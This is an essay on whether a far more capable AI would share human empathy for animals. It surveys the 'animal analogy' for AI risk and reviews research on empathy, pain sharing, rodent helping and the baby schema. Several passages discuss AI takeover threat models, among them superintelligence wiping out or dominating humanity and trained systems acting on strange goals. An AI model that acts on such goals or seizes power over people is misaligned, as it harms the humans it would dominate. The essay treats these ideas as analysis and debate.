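# Human empathy for animals and whether an artificial mind would share it

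## The question and the terms it needs

The animal analogy is the inference from how humans treat other animals to how an artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans would treat humans. It starts from the power humans have to do more or less as they like with most other animals. They raise and slaughter some for food, poison others as pests, and destroy many more by clearing the land they live on. They also pay for nature reserves, animal shelters and vets. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* points out that, for many species, survival now depends on whether humans decide to preserve them rather than on what the animals do themselves. If machines ever gained that sort of power over people, the human record with animals would be one of the few precedents for what might follow.

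People in AI research have compared humans' position under AI to animals' position under humans for more than half a century. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, imagined computers that had taken control and remarked, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from that remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine that he could imagine humans being to robots what dogs are to humans. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* interprets this as a reference to companionship and loyalty, though his words could also be read less warmly. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, speaks of the "gorilla problem", which the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine*. Gorillas are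 stronger than humans but still live at human mercy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari concedes that the analogy is imperfect but, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine".

*Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, a paper on what games very intelligent machines might play with people, discusses the relationship between humans and animals alongside those between adults and children and between experts and novices. Adults usually have reasons of kinship or duty to treat a child well, but people often have no such ties to a wild animal. The animal case is therefore a harder test of whether power comes with concern for the weaker party.

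### Two readings of the analogy

On the hopeful view, a more capable mind may spare weaker ones, or even look after them, as people do with some animals. Elon Musk gave a version of this view in April 2023, when he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned an AI devoted to seeking truth. He argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. In remarks quoted by Man of Many, he said that humans could hunt down every chimpanzee, but are glad that chimpanzees exist and hope to protect their habitats. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He wants companies to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel, and he cited human empathy for animals in support. He conceded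 that one might argue there is not enough of this empathy, but said that it exists.

On the gloomy reading, a more capable mind may treat humans the way humans treat animals. Musk has argued this side too, using the same example of apes. He told Axios that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them into a very small habitat. *Planet of the Apps* (2016), the Financial Times' review of Harari's book *Homo Deus*, asked whether computers will treat people tomorrow as people treat chickens today. Such treatment would not require hatred. In *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (October 2026), the campaign group Rise for Animals recounts a news interview in which the presenter said that she puts down poison when she finds an ant in her kitchen. She has nothing against ants but does not want them there.

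Humans have protected animals in reserves and also poisoned them, and this record alone cannot settle which a machine would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) would probably wipe humanity out, stress that humans protect animals unevenly. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they observe that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out in obscurity. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they note that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910 after the car arrived. They argue that the remaining horses are there because somebody finds them useful or loves them.

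One can accept those examples without accepting the forecast drawn from them. They illustrate that the fate of the weaker party depends on the motives of the stronger, so a prediction about machines has to consider what causes human concern. If people care for animals because their ancestors had to raise helpless young, a machine would lack that cause unless somebody supplied a substitute. If concern instead grows out of understanding other minds, a capable machine might acquire it along with its other abilities. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026), argues that whatever makes humans unusually nice to one another lies in their culture, and that people are now giving that culture to AIs much as they give it to children.

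Human harm to animals also has causes, and the gloomy reading depends on them in the same way. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Boudry quotes, says that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. Majid Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, likewise suspects that people project onto machines the drives that humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition. These replies weaken the claim that a machine would crave dominance. They are less effective against the ant example, where harm requires only some other purpose and a lack of concern. Chicken farming is a different case because it depends on a taste for meat, which a machine would have no obvious reason to share.

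Sparrow raises a difficulty for anyone content with the hopeful reading. Drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, he counts a person as dominated when somebody else can interfere arbitrarily in that person's choices, that is, without having to take the person's interests into account. A pet is unfree even if its kind owner never interferes, because everything it enjoys depends on the owner's continuing goodwill. There are therefore two separate questions: whether a machine would be kind to humans, and whether humans should want to live by its kindness. The causes of concern bear mainly on the first.

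### What "empathy" covers

Sutskever's phrase "human empathy for animals" combines several abilities that psychologists distinguish. An example shows the differences. A woman walking home finds a dog whimpering at the roadside after a driver hit it and left.

A woman hears a dog in distress, and her chest tightens. She has automatically taken on some of the dog's distress before working out what has happened. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, and it does not require her to understand the dog. Next she notices that the dog keeps one hind leg off the ground, guesses that the leg is broken, and realises that the frightened animal may take her outstretched hand for a threat. This is perspective-taking, which means working out what another being sees, wants or believes. She also wants the dog's pain to end for the dog's sake, so she wraps the animal in her coat and telephones a vet.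 Concern for another's suffering, together with a motive to help, is compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern.

"Empathy" can mean sharing another being's feelings or understanding them. A widely used definition from the primatologist Frans de Waal includes both. Vongas and Al Hajj (2015) adopt it in *The Evolution of Empathy and Women's Precarious Leadership Appointments*, a management paper with a short survey of the psychology. De Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll, with layers in the order in which the abilities evolved. Emotional contagion is the innermost and oldest layer, concern and consolation surround it, and perspective-taking is the outermost and most recent. This order does not imply that all of these abilities are at work whenever one of them is.

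Contagion, perspective-taking and compassion can easily occur without one another. The woman might find the whimpering so unpleasant that she hurries round the corner to get away from it. That would be contagion without compassion, because she relieves only her own distress. The vet who later treats the dog may feel hardly any contagion after twenty years in the job, and may help the dog more because she is calm. She does need perspective-taking to work out where it hurts as she presses along the leg and watches how the dog reacts. A torturer needs the same skill to learn where it hurts, what his victim dreads and how much the victim can bear, but he wants to cause suffering, while the vet wants to relieve it. The better he understands his victim, the more harm he can do.

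This difference matters a lot for the animal analogy. A machine that could predict exactly how a frightened person will feel and act would have shown something like perspective-taking, but a manipulator could use that prediction as well as a rescuer could. The hopeful reading therefore depends on the machine having a motive to help. A machine that reliably acted to relieve suffering might be enough for that reading even if it felt nothing. Whether a machine could feel anything is a further and much harder question.

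### Adaptation, by-product and contingency

When the woman stops for the dog, we can ask how her response works, including which nerves and hormones are involved and how she came to respond this way as she grew up. We can also ask why humans have such a response at all. Biologists call an answer to the first question proximate and an answer to the second ultimate, a distinction that Vongas and Al Hajj trace to the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. If the response evolved because it helped her ancestors leave descendants, it would confuse the two kinds of answer to conclude that she is thinking about descendants, or that her concern for the dog is disguised concern for herself.

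An adaptation is a trait that spread because its effects helped its bearers reproduce. For empathy, the usual candidate is parental responsiveness, since parents who read their infants' cries well would have kept more of them alive. A by-product is a trait that selection never favoured for itself and that exists only because it comes with an adaptation. The textbook case is the redness of blood. Animals have blood because it carries oxygen, and it is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries the oxygen.

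The woman's response to the dog could be a by-product or an adaptation, and it might feel the same to her either way. If selection shaped human hearing and nerves to respond to a baby's cry, and a dog's whimper happens to be similar enough to trigger the same response, then her response is a by-product. If people who looked after dogs raised more surviving children, perhaps because the dogs guarded the camp, then concern for dogs could be an adaptation in its own right.

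A trait is contingent when it depends on particular facts of history or construction, so that another mind could easily lack it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the human preference for preserving nature a "weird contingent drive", in effect contrasting it with things that almost any capable agent would have reason to do. Russell gives survival as an example of such a thing. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to survive whatever its other goals are. Boudry doubts that AI systems must have goals in this sense, but the example shows what a non-contingent trait would look like.

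Whether a trait is an adaptation or a by-product is independent of whether it is contingent. Parental care, for example, is an adaptation, but it is contingent on a life cycle in which helpless young need looking after. Sutskever suggests that people model others with the same brain circuit they use to model themselves, because this is the most efficient way to do it, and that empathy for animals emerges as a result. On that account empathy would be a by-product, but if reusing one circuit is efficient for any learning system, a machine might well end up with the same by-product. He offered this as a conjecture, and he also assumed that the AI would itself be sentient.

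### How a language model is made

In a comment on *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the analogy fails because animals did not create humans. Another replied that humans will not create advanced AI in the relevant sense either. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can explain what each line is for, whereas training a neural network is an automatic search for an internal arrangement that scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Resources for Chapter 2*, where they describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted". The strength of the objection depends on what the search involves.

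A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of making one, developers have the model go through an enormous quantity of text, most of it by humans, and predict each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be part of a word) from the words before it. Given "The dog yelped when she touched its", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the next word in the text is "leg", the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "leg", which is about 0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent and about 4.6 for 1 per cent. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of these steps the model predicts well,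 and to do so it has had to learn a great deal about what injured dogs do and how people react to them, though nobody wrote any of this in as rules. The text contains cruelty as well as kindness, which is why Hanson can expect AIs to learn civility from human culture while Rise for Animals expects them to pick up the human habit of using whatever seems less intelligent.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change this in post-training. They train the model to imitate examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The scores may come from human judges, from another model that stands in for them, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers thus reward behavior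 that looks helpful and honest, but people disagree about what goals this produces in the model. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system that behaves well in training could still develop strange goals and act on them in new surroundings.

Training resembles natural selection because both keep what succeeds by some measure, whatever inner workings produce that success. They differ in who sets the measure. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more surviving offspring than others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competing generations of AI models already meet these conditions and that selfish systems will result. Boudry, who wrote a reply with the philosopher Simon Friederich, agrees that the conditions are met but rejects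 the conclusion that selfish systems will result. He compares AI development to dog breeding, where the breeder decides which animals reproduce and removes the aggressive ones, though Boudry adds that dogs still sometimes bite. His comparison concerns selection among whole models, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a single model and involves no reproduction.

How evolution used genes to give humans their social motives is poorly understood, and Sutskever told Patel that he finds it mysterious. A genome could plausibly connect the brain's reward system to a smell, because smell is a chemical signal with its own sensor. But people also reliably care about being in good standing with their neighbours, which no sensor detects and the brain has to work out from many pieces of information. Sutskever considered whether the genome makes activity at a fixed location in the brain rewarding,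 but rejected the idea because people who lose half of their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. He knows of no good alternative hypothesis, so developers have no biological method to copy.

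## How empathy works and where it came from

Nobody can yet explain how genes give an animal a social motive, but researchers can describe much of what happens when one animal meets another in distress. The observer perceives a signal, such as a cry or a grimace, which activates some of the observer's own emotional and bodily states. The observer then controls those states, or fails to, and may go on to help. If any of these steps fails, the distressed animal may get no help.

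### From a signal to a response

In *Empathy* (2002), the psychologist Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed the perception-action model. When an animal attends to another's state, its brain automatically activates its own representations of that state, roughly the patterns of activity that would occur if it were in the same state. Those representations then prompt changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat or tightened muscles, unless something inhibits them. For example, a man who sees a colleague shut her fingers in a drawer winces and pulls back his own hand before he has thought about what she feels. Preston and de Waal apply the word "empathy", in both its senses, to everything that starts this way. Their model also accounts for the common finding that people and animals respond more strongly to victims they know, to victims who resemble them and to troubles they have been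 through themselves, because in those cases they have more of their own experience to activate.

The response starts early in life. In Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy*, de Waal writes that one crying newborn in a maternity ward sets off the others, but artificial noise does not. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites experiments in which infants could tell recordings of their own cries from those of another infant, which suggests that they don't simply mistake another baby's cry for their own.

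De Waal also describes a mouse experiment that Dale Langford and her colleagues at McGill University published in 2006. They put two mice in transparent tubes and injected one or both with diluted acetic acid, which causes a mild stomach ache and makes a mouse stretch and writhe. An injected mouse writhed more if its partner was writhing too, but only if the two shared a cage. To check that the mice were not just copying a movement, the team exposed the observers to a different source of pain, a hot lamp. Mice that could see a cagemate with a stomach ache pulled away from the heat sooner. Timing is another reason to doubt mimicry. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* reports that a rodent that sees more writhing or freezing does more of it overall, but the two animals' movements do not line up moment by moment. De Waal cautiously concludes that watching a cagemate in pain intensified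 the mouse's own pain, but that this does not prove it felt the other's.

### Why sharing distress is not enough

Contagion alone may make an observer look for comfort or hurry away, as the woman might from the injured dog. De Waal once watched an infant rhesus monkey scream after a bite until eight other infants had climbed on top of it, pushing and pulling at one another and the victim. They seemed to want comfort as much as to give it. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* notes that in people, too, shared pain can turn into personal distress that gets in the way of helping.

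Comforting others seems to depend on regulating one's own emotions. The young bonobos that scream least when frightened are also the first to reassure others. In the same Scientific American article, the neurobiologist Peggy Mason reports a related pattern in human brains. When people watch someone else's pain, the medial prefrontal cortex, which is important for self-control, works more closely with the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotional arousal, than when they are in pain themselves.

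De Waal's Russian doll model, with contagion at the core and perspective-taking on the outside, fits this order of events. It also implies that the outer abilities depend on the inner ones. *Animal empathy reconsidered* accepts that a basic link between perceiving and responding may exist in many species, but objects to the strictly linear sequence and proposes a profile with five dimensions instead. *Increased activation in the bilateral anterior insulae in response to others* offers some support for this view in humans, noting that people's skill at sharing feelings is largely independent of their skill at working out what others think. If so, perspective-taking could develop in a mind with little or no contagion.

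### The case for parental care

Newborn mammals and the chicks of many birds depend on an adult who notices their needs and has a motive to meet them. The neuroscientist Jean Decety and his colleagues argue that sensitivity to others' needs would most readily evolve in this setting. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage (2023) adopt the argument in *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them* and add that the resulting care extends beyond offspring to relatives, friends and other members of a group. Some philosophers, known as care ethicists, have reached a similar view from the study of morality. They hold that moral concern grows out of close relationships, above all those in a family, as Wrage (2022) explains in *Caring animals and care ethics*.

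Several kinds of evidence fit this account. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* traces mammals' response to distress to evolutionarily old parts of the brain, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, and to hormonal systems that also serve attachment and parental care. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage cite research in which caring for people other than one's own children activated brain regions usually involved in parenting. Another region, the anterior insula, responds more strongly to other people's pain in mothers than in women without children, although this comparison alone cannot establish whether motherhood caused the difference.

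An experiment on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, comes closer to showing a cause. A vole grooms a familiar companion more after the companion has been stressed, even if the vole did not see it happen. When researchers blocked receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex for oxytocin, a hormone important in parental behaviour, the extra grooming stopped.

Parental care need not explain all of empathy. Preston and de Waal say their mechanism supports alarm as well as a mother's responsiveness to her infant. A bird that takes fright when its neighbour does may escape a hawk it has not seen, which would favour emotional contagion even in a species that never tended its young. Care for helpless offspring better explains why another's distress should produce a wish to help. Vongas and Al Hajj also describe a second route to helping, reciprocal altruism. Selection can favour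 helping an unrelated individual if the two meet repeatedly, the giver loses less than the receiver gains, and the receiver later returns the help. This would favour concern for reliable partners and indifference to cheats.

### Do people use their own pain to feel for others?

Sutskever's conjecture, that people model others with the brain circuits they use to model themselves, resembles an older idea in neuroscience called shared representations. Scientists have studied it most closely for pain. Brain scans have repeatedly shown activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same areas respond to many striking events that have nothing to do with pain. The smallest unit of a scan also covers thousands of neurons, so different cells could be active in the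 two cases.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, ran a more direct test by reducing people's own pain and checking whether their response to another person's pain fell too. A doctor gave one group a pill with no active ingredient, describing it as an expensive and highly effective painkiller. To reinforce this belief, the experimenters secretly gave these participants weaker electric shocks while telling them that the shocks were strong. In the scanner, participants sometimes received a brief shock to the back of the hand, and sometimes a screen indicated that a woman they had met earlier was receiving one. She was working for the experimenters and received no shocks. The participants knew that she had taken no painkiller, so they had no reason to think that her shocks hurt less.

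The placebo group rated their own pain lower than the control group did. They also rated the woman's pain lower and found it less unpleasant to watch. Activity in the two brain areas, taken together, was lower by similar amounts for their own pain and for hers, but activity in the right insula did not clearly differ between the groups for her pain.

In a second experiment, without brain scans, every participant received the placebo treatment, but half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for opioids, including the painkilling ones the body makes. Those who took it gave higher ratings on all three measures, as if the placebo had not worked. Rütgen and colleagues concede that naltrexone may have acted only on the participants' own pain, which in turn changed their empathy.

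The same laboratory in Vienna has since given naltrexone without a placebo painkiller. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, told participants that their pills would improve the scanner's signal, to avoid creating expectations about pain. Each person took naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in the other. The team predicted that blocking the body's natural painkillers would increase both a person's own pain and their empathy for another's. Instead, the participants' own pain and their discomfort at the other person's pain both fell. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The last column compares the same people across two sessions, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

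| | Placebo painkiller, against control group | Naltrexone added to placebo painkiller | Naltrexone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Rütgen and colleagues, first | Rütgen and colleagues, second | Braunstein and colleagues |
| People analysed | 102 | 50 | 35 |
| Own pain | 0.79 lower | 0.62 higher | 0.43 lower |
| Pain attributed to the other person | 0.52 lower | 0.70 higher | 0.21 lower (not significant) |
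| Unpleasantness of watching | 0.44 lower | 0.63 higher | 0.36 lower |

The first experiment is stronger evidence than a brain scan alone because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. But they excluded ten of the 120 volunteers from the analysis because the placebo did not work on them, and they did not filter the control group in an equivalent way. People who respond to placebos may differ from others in ways that also affect how they rate a stranger's pain. The 2026 result is harder to interpret. A person's own pain and their discomfort at another's changed together, as the theory predicts, but in the wrong direction, and a theory that fits a change in either direction is easier to confirm. Braunstein and colleagues point out that all the placebo studies come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated, though other researchers have reported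 similar effects with paracetamol, a real painkiller.

The effect may extend to behaviour as well as ratings. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) let participants reduce someone else's pain through physical effort. The 45 people who had responded to a placebo painkiller put in less effort than the 45 in the control group. They also chose to help less often, though only at the lowest level of help. However, unlike in the 2015 study, the two groups did not differ in reported empathy, so the finding only partly supports the link between feeling and helping.

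Other scientists dispute what the overlap in brain activity between feeling pain and seeing it in others means. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* reports that some researchers think the shared activity reflects arousal or unpleasant feeling in general, while others deny that the brain has any shared representation of pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked at detailed patterns of activity instead of broad regions and found that the patterns for one's own pain could be separated from those for another's. According to *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, as many as a quarter of people say that they feel pain when they see someone else in pain, and their brains show more overlap than other people's.

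Recording from single cells in rats avoids the problem of blurred scans. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found neurons that responded both when a laser hurt the rat and when the rat watched another receive shocks. Most of these cells did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear, so they were not just signalling danger. When the team switched the region off, rats froze less when they saw another rat shocked but just as much when they heard the sound. This is good evidence that some of the same cells in rats respond to the animal's own pain and to another's, and affect what the animal does. In humans, it seems likely that dulling a person's own pain somewhat dulls their response to other people's, but Rütgen and colleagues claim only that the two responses partly overlap, mainly in how unpleasant pain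 is.

### Rats that open doors

Freezing when another animal is in pain doesn't help that animal. To test whether rodents would help, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Within days the free rat learned to open the door, and then did so quickly and apparently on purpose.

The experimenters took this as a sign of empathy, but the free rat might only have wanted company or wanted to explore the tube, so they ran controls for both. Free rats kept opening the door even when it released the trapped rat into a separate space, which gave them no companion. They opened it less often when the tube was empty. Neither control is decisive. The rats in the separate-space test had already learned to open the door and may have continued out of habit, and a rat looking for company would also open an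 empty tube less often.

Later experiments have not settled the argument. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, confirmed that rats open the door sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which fits either motive. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*, a mouse that met two trapped companions usually freed one, climbed into the open tube and stayed there. It took much longer to free the second, and some mice never did. A mouse concerned for its companions should have been about as quick with both. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* questions whether the trapped animal suffers at all. *Exploring rodent prosociality* treats it as frightened and stressed, and also describes versions of the test in which the trapped rat sits in water. Rats usually dislike water, so distress is easier to accept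 in those versions.

Whatever a rat's motive for freeing another, its social experience affects which rats it will free. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats released strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a different strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they released strangers of that strain too. The team also had mothers of another strain raise some rats from birth, without contact with their own strain. As adults, these rats helped strangers of the strain that had raised them, so helping did not depend on recognising genetic relatives.

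Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a different kind of apparent rescue in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*. They found that mice tended their unconscious companions in a way that helped wake them, through a connection between the tongue and the brain. A separate study in *Science* described mice examining an unconscious cagemate's mouth and pulling out its tongue. A wish for company explains this less easily than it explains opening a tube, because an unconscious mouse provides little company, though waking it would provide more. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, asks whether the mice intend to revive their companions. A mouse might investigate a strangely still companion and wake it without meaning to.

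### Where the mechanism fails

Some people perceive suffering and are hardly moved by it. Psychologists use the term callous-unemotional traits for insensitivity to other people's welfare. Hernandez Lallement (2016) describes these traits as characteristic of psychopathy. A person with such traits may still be good at predicting what others will do.

Rivalry can suppress or even reverse empathy in people who otherwise have it. In Langford's experiment, a male mouse that saw an unfamiliar male in pain became less sensitive to pain himself. De Waal compares this with a human study by Tania Singer and her colleagues, also from 2006. Seeing a cooperative partner in pain activated pain-related brain areas in both sexes. But when men saw the pain of a man who had treated them unfairly, areas associated with pleasure became active, although the men had no difficulty recognising that he was in pain.

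The perception-action model also implies that empathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. It holds that empathy starts from a signal that an observer can see or hear, and a figure such as "40,000 dead" contains no face or cry. A reader can imagine one of the dead and respond to that person, but cannot do so 40,000 times. On this model, concern that did grow in proportion would have to come from somewhere else, such as reasoning or a moral rule.

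### What depends on a body or an upbringing

Emotional contagion, as Preston and de Waal describe it, consists partly of bodily changes, so a mind without a body could have at most something analogous. First-hand experience also seems to matter. Rütgen and colleagues cite patients who cannot feel a particular kind of pleasant touch and who misjudge how it feels to others, and patients with damage to the anterior insula, who show less empathy for pain. Perspective-taking does not obviously require a body or first-hand experience. De Waal remarks that imagining another's situation can be "a cold affair", like understanding how an aeroplane flies. The wish to help is the hardest part of empathy to assess for an artificial mind. In mammals it seems to rely on hormones and brain circuits that also serve parental care, but we cannot learn from animal experiments whether a different kind of system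 could produce it.

The tendency to catch another's distress does not require a long upbringing, as the crying newborns show. Church's 1959 experiments on rats also suggest this. Rats that had never been shocked still pressed a food lever less when they saw another rat shocked, though the effect was weaker than in rats that had been shocked, and it soon wore off. Upbringing may affect how far the tendency develops, but the evidence is mixed. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* suggests that early attachment may shape the capacity for empathy. In *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation*, however, separating young rats from their mothers did not change how hard they later worked to free a cagemate, although their housing did. There is clearer evidence that upbringing affects whom an animal helps, since rats that grew up with another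 strain freed strangers of that strain.

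## Why infant-like features draw care

In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that human adults recognize helpless young who need care partly by their shape. He listed features that small children have and adults mostly lack, and argued that seeing them produces tenderness and an urge to look after whoever has them. The list is known as the baby schema, from his German word *Kindchenschema*.

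### What Lorenz claimed

*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates Lorenz's original list of infant-like features: a relatively large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Most later research deals only with the face and usually adds a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz drew but did not list.

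He thought these features acted as a releaser, the ethologists' term for a simple stimulus that triggers a particular pattern of behaviour without any learning. If so, a face with more of the features should seem cuter and attract more care, and anything of the right shape should draw the same response, whatever its age or species. His well-known drawing illustrates this second prediction. One pair is a child and a man, but the others are all adult animals: a jerboa and a hare, a Pekinese and a hound, and a robin and a golden oriole. People often mistake the drawing for a comparison of young and old.

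### Altering a baby's face

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of the idea, because a cute baby may also have nicer hair or a more symmetrical face. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues therefore used software to make two new versions of each of 17 infant portraits. One had a wider face, higher forehead, larger eyes and smaller nose and mouth than average, and the other had the opposite proportions. They kept every measurement within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked like those of normal babies.

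Glocker and colleagues recruited 122 students and analysed the answers of 106. Of these, 62 rated how cute each baby was, and the other 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it. Both ratings were highest for the rounder version and lowest for the narrower one. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but its test statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.82 for cuteness and 0.66 for the wish to care. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a manipulation accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors in the analysis. These effects are very large, probably partly because each student saw every baby three times and knew that it would appear in several versions, which invites comparison.

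Men and women found the same babies cute but differed in their wish to care for them. Both were less willing to care for the narrow-faced version, but only women wanted to care for the rounder version more than for the unaltered one. For men, the experiment is better evidence that looking less babyish reduces the wish to care than that looking more babyish increases it.

The same team then showed the faces to 16 childless women in a brain scanner. In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), they report that the rounder faces produced more activity than the other versions in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards. They suggest that this activity motivates care. But the region responds to many kinds of reward, so the women may just have enjoyed looking at the faces. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, another group ran two similar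 studies with mothers and found no difference in brain response. In *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (2018), Bos, Spencer and Montoya found that activity in reward areas was related to how much 23 childless women said they wanted to care for infants. The researchers expected a dose of oxytocin to strengthen the response, but it weakened it.

To explain why childless students respond to a stranger's baby, Glocker and colleagues point to the theory that human ancestors raised children cooperatively, with older siblings and other women helping the mother. In such a group, a baby would benefit if its looks drew care from any potential carer, related or not. A response that does not depend on kinship could easily extend to other species.

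### Puppies, kittens and cars

*Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* (Golle, Lisibach and colleagues, 2013) used after-effects to test whether people judge human and animal cuteness by the same process. When people look at one kind of face for a while, their sense of what is average shifts towards it, and the next face seems different by contrast. In the first experiment, 24 students rated babies' faces at 3.29 on a six-point scale after looking at very cute babies, and at 4.03 after looking at less cute ones. In the second, another 24 students rated the same babies at 3.21 after looking at cute puppies and 3.36 after less cute ones. The effect was smaller after puppies (partial eta squared of 0.22) than after babies (0.64).

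Golle and colleagues conclude that a common mechanism codes the cuteness of both species. The transfer from puppies to babies supports this conclusion, but it was only 0.15 of a point. It could also have arisen at a later stage, if seeing very cute puppies made students stricter in how they used the rating scale.

In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (2014), Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues applied Glocker's method to dogs and cats as well as people. They showed 50 children aged three to six two versions of the same face side by side. The children looked slightly longer at the more infant-like version, whatever the species, but the difference came mainly from the adult faces. Another 32 children and 58 adults then rated faces for cuteness from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

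| Face | Children: more infant-like version | Children: less infant-like version | Adults: more infant-like version | Adults: less infant-like version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Human baby | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult dog | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Puppy | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Adult cat | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Kitten | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

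Overall, the more infant-like versions scored higher, and the size of the effect did not differ reliably between species. But species often mattered more than proportions. The children rated even the less infant-like adult dogs above the more infant-like human babies. Borgi and colleagues accept that infantile features only partly explain the appeal of animals, and that attitudes and experience probably contribute.

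Objects can also draw this response. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, altered pictures of car fronts to look more like babies' faces, for instance by enlarging the headlights. Their 57 participants responded more warmly to the baby-faced cars, in both their ratings and their facial muscle activity, and the effect persisted when they saw the cars again. Designers can exploit the same response in toys and robots.

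Lorenz's belief that the response is innate has less support. Three-year-olds have already seen many cartoons and soft toys, so their response may be learned. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant ones. One study of older children found a preference for infants at ages seven to ten, but another found it only from age 13 or 14 in girls and about two years later in boys.

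It is also unclear whether other species respond to the same features. Infant apes have rounder faces and relatively larger eyes than adult apes, but chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans, seem to rely more on colour. In one experiment that Kawaguchi and Waller describe, chimpanzees looked longer at infant faces than at adult ones, but this interest fell when the researchers removed the infants' distinctive colouring. In another, colour mattered more than shape when chimpanzees distinguished infants from adults. Kawaguchi and Waller suggest that strong sensitivity to the baby schema could be unique to humans, whose infants need an especially large amount of care. Any species that raises its young may need some way to recognise them, but it does not seem to need the human response to big eyes and round cheeks.

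### From feeling to conduct

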